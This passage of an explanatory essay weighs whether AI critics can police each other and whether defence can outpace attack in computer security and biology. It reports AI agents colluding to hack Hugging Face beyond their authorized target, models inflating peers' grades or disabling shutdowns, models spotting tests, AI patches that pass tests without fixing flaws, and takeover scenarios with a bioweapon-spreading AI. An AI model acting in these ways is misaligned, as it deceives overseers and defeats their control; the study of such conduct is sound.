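He argues that developers have ordinary reasons to choose the right-hand column. For example, several different systems give better answers than one, and independent critics catch more mistakes.

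If one refusal can ruin a scheme, people need only one honest AI critic, not a loyal majority, but they have to believe it. In the invented example with ten AIs, all ten are misaligned in about one case in ten million if their flaws are independent, but in one case in five if they share a single flaw. Most of the protection therefore comes from differences between the AIs, and more copies of the same model add very little. People would also have to tolerate false alarms and sometimes decide which of two disagreeing AIs is right about a subject that both understand better than people do.

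In an online discussion of these ideas, Yudkowsky said there was a certain hubris in expecting to trap twenty much smarter entities in a situation where they all lose by not cooperating, since they might think of a strategy that the designer hadn't. Drexler replied that people were dismissing promising approaches to controlling AI because of this worry, and that they would need something like a theorem to justify this, not just general remarks about smart entities. Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof. He accepted that fairly weak AIs might fail to cooperate with each other, but asked what anyone could do with weak AIs that would stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later.

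Drexler answered that "weak" systems could still be excellent at engineering, planning and testing defences, and could help people prepare before stronger AIs arrived. Yudkowsky also objected on practical grounds to AIs that spy on each other, because they have to think about minds and deception. He would rather build an AI that thinks about a single engineering problem and sets off an alarm if it starts thinking about minds at all.

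Other participants objected more specifically that copies of one AI may have no reason to betray each other, and that people can hardly limit communication between models that all run on the internet. Drexler replied that these examples show only that some arrangements fail, and that he needs only some that work. His reply is fair for a laboratory that controls its own systems, but weaker for a whole economy, where thousands of companies would each choose their own arrangement and many would choose the cheapest.

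### How present models treat people and each other

An incident in July 2026 tested several of Drexler's conditions. AI agents being evaluated at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents met on a hidden message board, shared over 70,000 files and messages, and set up a hierarchy. About 700 joined the attack, and some gave up their own chance of success to help the group. The hack lasted several days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which three outside researchers wrote after working at OpenAI for a total of six days.

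The agents cooperated despite their large number. They all came from one company and could communicate freely, and the attack went ahead even though about 500 of them did not take part. But they were trying to do well on a test and had no evident plan against humanity. The incident is good evidence that current AIs can organize themselves without permission, but weaker evidence about whose side they would take in a larger conflict.

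Experiments have tested more directly whether one model will protect another from people. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, gave eight models from six developers routine tasks at a fictional company. Some graded another AI's work, and others managed the files that contained the other AI. If the model did its job properly, the company would shut the other AI down. Nobody told the models to protect it, but all eight sometimes did, for instance by inflating its grades or disabling the shutdown. They did this even for AIs that had been uncooperative, and more for ones that had been helpful.

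The rates varied a lot. Kahn reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted partner in 99.7 percent of trials. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly, calling the shutdown unethical and refusing to continue. For people who rely on a monitoring AI, an open refusal is much less dangerous than a false report, because after a refusal they know to find another monitor.

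Dawn Song, who led the research, said her team did not know why the models behave this way. Possible explanations include role-playing, imitation of training data and an overly broad idea of harm. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the researchers' own centre, explains that "peer-preservation" is a description of what the models did, not a claim about their intentions.

*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a later replication, makes solidarity among AIs a less likely explanation. It confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios with five of the models, although Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. It then replaced the AI being scored with a human employee who would lose their job over a low score. Across the four models in this comparison, the amount of protection did not differ significantly between humans and AIs.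 Within one family of models, the smaller ones generally protected others more, so the behaviour may not increase with capability.

This is reassuring for anyone who fears that AIs already favour their own kind, but less reassuring for oversight. A monitor that goes easy on whoever it judges would also go easy on a misaligned AI, especially one that had been a helpful colleague.

Newer models may follow limits better. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra includes a test based on the Hugging Face incident. The older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time when it ran without the usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But GPT-6 Astra also mentions much more often that it thinks it is being tested. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported that the outside evaluator Apollo Research considered its own tests of the model less useful for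 this reason.

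## Whether defence can keep up with attack in computer security and biology

Even if no AI is far ahead and most AIs serve people, a misaligned AI could still win if attack is much easier than defence. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) explains that the balance depends on who is fighting and over what. For example, a country might be hard to invade but easy to hack.

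One common measure is how much an attacker must spend to beat a given defence. If it takes $3 million of forces to beat $1 million of defences, the ratio is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this ratio can change when both sides double their spending. An attacker can go around a wall that covers half a border, but a wall twice as long closes the border. France did not extend the Maginot Line, its chain of border forts, along the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 Germany went around it. Garfinkel and Dafoe find it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

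"How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) presents simple models of ground invasions and of the search for unknown software flaws. In both, growing investment by the two sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later. When both sides search a program only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so the defender misses most of those the attacker finds. When both search very thoroughly, the defender finds nearly all the flaws, leaving few for the attacker to use.

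The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok has argued that the balance between attack and defence rarely changes, since the rate of deaths in conflict shows no long-run trend. O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, answers that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance, because they also depend on how often anyone chooses to attack. Nuclear weapons made it far easier to destroy a city, but fear of retaliation has kept their owners from using them on each other.

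### Finding flaws and fixing them

An invented example shows how much depends on repairs. A program has N flaws. The attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of each other, and the defender patches a share q of the flaws it finds. The attacker can use a flaw if it has found it and the defender hasn't both found and patched it, so on average it has N × p × (1 − pq) usable flaws. With 100 flaws, the results are:

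| Chance of finding each flaw (p) | Usable flaws if the defender patches all it finds (q = 1) | Usable flaws if it patches half (q = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 49.5 |

If the defender patches every flaw it finds, then as tools for finding flaws improve, the number of unpatched flaws the attacker finds rises and then falls, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts. If the defender patches only half of the flaws it finds, the number only rises. In general, the number peaks when each side finds a share p = 1/(2q) of all flaws, where q is the share of its finds that the defender patches. So if defenders patch half or less of what they find, better tools for finding flaws never start to help them.

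An attacker may also need only one usable flaw. Even with perfect patching, both sides would have to find about 99 percent of the flaws before the attacker's expected number of usable flaws fell below one. At that point, the attacker would still have at least one about 63 percent of the time. Programmers can limit the damage by isolating the parts of a system from each other, so that an intruder needs several flaws to reach anything important.

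The example assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If they use similar AIs, they will tend to find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe expect to help the defender. If both find exactly the same flaws, the attacker has none left once the defender patches them all, but still has 45 if p is 0.9 and the defender patches only half. The example also leaves out new flaws, which programmers and AIs add whenever they write code. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence would win decisively in the long run if defenders could find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

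### Computer security in 2026

Microsoft used to publish about 100 security advisories a month, but *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) reports 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Dontje, who writes for Cisco's security research group Talos, attributes the rise to AI models, particularly Anthropic's Mythos, searching through old code. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the number of flaws publicly recorded during 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The French technology site Clubic reported that month that this was more than twice the total for 2025, and that attackers were still exploiting only about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws.

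If the exploited share stays at 1.4 percent, doubling the number of flaws doubles the number exploited. Other counts show slower growth. Dontje reports that known exploited flaws rose by 37 percent over a year in which recorded flaws rose by 105 percent, and that attackers had used only three of Microsoft's 975 flaws from September. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, against 127 in all of 2025, which is a monthly rate about two-thirds higher. These sources count different things, since 1.4 percent of 100,000 would be 1,400 flaws, ten times Google's figure. All of them show exploitation rising, and none shows it rising faster than discovery.

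Some security professionals take this as good news. Dontje expects the numbers to level off and then fall once companies have cleaned up their old code and use AI to check new code before releasing it. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quotes a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck who thinks AI has so far helped people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them.

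Google's researchers are less optimistic, because they found that attackers are getting better at using AI to study published patches and then attack anyone who hasn't installed them. For example, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more were using it within seven. A hospital that installs updates once a month would have been exposed for weeks, even though the company had released a fix. In the example above, q should therefore count only the patches that users install in time.

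Fixing flaws also looks like the weak point for open-source software, which much of the internet runs on and volunteers often maintain. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to Mythos to find flaws in important software. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it finds in open-source projects. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in the ledger, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers (Poireault, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026), so about 4 percent of the reported flaws had been fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings to the ledger but only 15 fixes.

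If q were 0.04, an attacker that found 90 of the 100 flaws in the example could use about 87 of them. The true value of q for all software must be much higher. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Many of the findings may also not matter. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received from Anthropic's new scanning service.

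Sorting real flaws from false ones takes skilled people, and there aren't enough of them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. Meanwhile, models went from finding under 20 percent of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. If p rose from 0.2 to 0.85 in the example, the attacker's usable flaws would fall from 16 to about 13 if defenders patched every flaw they found, but rise from 18 to about 49 if they patched only half.

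AI could also write the patches, but it has been worse at this. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two models to repair six serious and complicated flaws. The models seldom closed every route to an attack without also changing how the program behaved. Often they fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or wrote a patch that passed the tests but left the cause in place. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and developers have since released stronger models than the two in the study (ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8). Still, attackers have an easier standard to meet, because an attack may be worth trying even if it fails nine times out of ten, and nobody would install patches that unreliable.

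AI agents have also been the intruders. OpenAI's agents kept up their attack on Hugging Face for days, although both companies had better access to AI than almost any other possible victim. In September, Google said its Gemini model had breached three companies during a security test, according to The Record. In cases like these, the developer is the best-placed defender because it can switch the agents off. An ordinary company under attack can only guard its own computers, probably with an older model than the one attacking it.

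### Why biology is harder to defend

A software company can send a patch to a billion computers overnight. Defending people against a new disease takes much longer because it means changing their bodies and buildings. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to future work, and it isn't obvious that their result applies to them, because the result requires that defenders can eventually cover every point of attack.

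In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) considers a doomsday cult that asks a superintelligence for an engineered virus. He thinks the best sceptical reply is that society would stop the cult in other ways, such as controlling laboratory equipment, screening orders for synthetic DNA and policing, with help from superintelligent AI. He expects this to work in the short term, since people have dealt with the early problems of thousands of inventions as they came up. But it works only while dangers grow slowly enough for institutions to adapt. He adds that some simple weapons are very hard to defend against, and that nothing guarantees a matching defence for each attack.

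He mentions mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules, which some scientists believe immune systems would fail to recognize. Several researchers who had been working toward such organisms publicly stopped and explained the danger in the journal *Science*. Prevention succeeded in this case, but it relied on the people with the necessary skills choosing to stop.

DNA-synthesis screening is meant to prevent attacks in a similar way. Companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous organism. Screening is cheap and works before anyone gets sick, but a single supplier that doesn't check can undo much of the benefit. AI also makes the checking harder. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software missed many of them. Before publishing,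 the team worked with the suppliers on an update that caught most of the redesigned proteins, though not all. In this case the defenders found the gap before any known attacker did.

If prevention fails, the next defence is to detect the outbreak early, for example by looking for unfamiliar genetic sequences in sewage. But detection only helps if there is a way to respond. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, yet regulators in Europe and the United States authorized the first Covid vaccines only in December. Testing and manufacturing took most of that time, so designing the vaccine faster, which is where AI helps most directly, would have saved little. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, wants to cut the wait to 100 days.

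Whether 100 days is soon enough for a vaccine depends on how fast the disease spreads. If infections double every ten days, one case becomes about a thousand in that time. If they doubled every three days, one case would become more cases than there are people in the world, though the spread would slow as fewer people were left to infect. Other measures therefore have to slow the disease until a vaccine is ready.

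Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, argued in a 2022 report that vaccines would arrive too late if someone deliberately released a virus in many places. He recommended better protective equipment for essential workers and germ-killing lights for indoor spaces. Both can work against a new virus, but only if someone has made and distributed them in advance.

In July 2026 the biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (2026) reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit, was urging policymakers to prepare now for a "Bio Mythos" moment. The name seems to refer to a model that changes biology as suddenly as Mythos changed the search for software flaws. Microsoft published ten times as many advisories within a few months, but a country would struggle to increase its stock of masks or air filters tenfold that quickly.

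### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, thinks people can deliberately shift the balance toward defence. He set out the idea in his essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. Andreessen wanted technology in general to advance faster. Buterin agreed technology is usually good but thought AI might be an exception. According to a summary by the Center for AI Safety, he preferred building technologies that protect people to giving governments control of AI. He calls this approach defensive acceleration, or d/acc.

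Vitalik Buterin proposes other measures alongside defence. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025) summarizes his January 2025 follow-up essay, which suggests legal liability for those who build, deploy and use AI. The essay also proposes a way to pause industrial AI hardware, and such a pause could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he accepted that his hopes depend on how AI grows, since a small lead gets larger if growth speeds up.

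In July 2025 Buterin applied the idea to "AI 2027", a scenario published that April by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors. In its darker ending, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 quietly spreads biological weapons in 2030 and kills nearly everyone. Kokotajlo (2025) reprinted Buterin's reply in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and commented on it point by point.

Buterin mainly objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though the same scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

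He estimates that better indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, telling infected people at once by a factor of three, and even simple ways of strengthening the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would cut spread by a factor of 18, enough to stop a measles outbreak from growing, since a person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune. But the estimate depends heavily on coverage. If each measure reached only half of the relevant places or people, the combined factor would be about 2.9, and a disease that otherwise causes 15 new infections per case would still cause about five.

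Buterin thinks a good chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already holds a strong position from attacking, though he doesn't promise that people would win cleanly. He is more confident about computer security, where he admits he is more optimistic than most experts. He expects that developers will eventually find all the important flaws in a program before they release it, at least in the systems that keep people alive. Like LeCun, he wants each person to have a loyal AI assistant to protect them against persuasion, but he thinks the assistant could be slightly less capable than the persuader and still help.

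### What the critics think he leaves out

Kokotajlo agrees that a friendly AI could stop any particular attack if it prepared carefully, but he expects nobody to have such an AI. In his scenario, the leading companies merge with or crush their rivals, and the few AIs at the top are all misaligned. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, adds in the comments that these AIs would also build the filters and vaccines, and could build bad ones or never build the ones that mattered.

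Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, suggests that the company could ask human experts for the fifty best defensive projects and compare their list with the AI's, since a missing good idea would be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubts that anyone would act on such a gap. An AI could fund plenty of impressive projects, and people would disagree about whether the missing ones were a sign of bad intent. Davidson's test might still catch crude sabotage, particularly before AIs know much more than the experts do.

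Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagree about how much it matters if aligned AIs are a few months behind. Kokotajlo thinks they would probably lose if they were six months behind. He would feel better if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects that making an AI aligned will delay a company by more than that. Researchers call this delay an alignment tax. If the delay is four months and capability doubles every three, the aligned AI has about 40 percent of its rival's capability. If capability doubles every month, it has about 6 percent. Davidson replies that a takeover also needs factories and machines, which may take years to build, so being six months behind matters less than it seems. His argument doesn't apply to an AI that can do enough damage with existing laboratories and computers.

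Yudkowsky objects that people don't build defences in time even when they could. He asks why nobody had an AI ready to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots were encouraging. He also notes that governments didn't shut down risky virus research after Covid, much less pay for defences in advance. Buterin concedes part of this, saying many of his measures are technically feasible but unrealistic to deploy quickly, and that his argument gets stronger the later powerful AI arrives.

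Defenders also have to obey the law, which a misaligned AI can ignore. If a misaligned AI copies itself onto rented computers in ten countries, a bank's security AI can protect the bank's network but can't lawfully break into those computers to delete the copies. Police could get a warrant, though only in their own country, and an army that acted abroad might start a war. But lawful defenders can work openly and get help from the companies that own the computers.

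Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", because hunting requires someone with enough power to watch everybody, and a misaligned AI could take over that power. Kokotajlo answers that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, since giving everyone body armour isn't practical. He also thinks armour wouldn't be enough, because even if France had an unhackable power grid, it would still face the robot armies that Consensus-1 had built in the United States and China.
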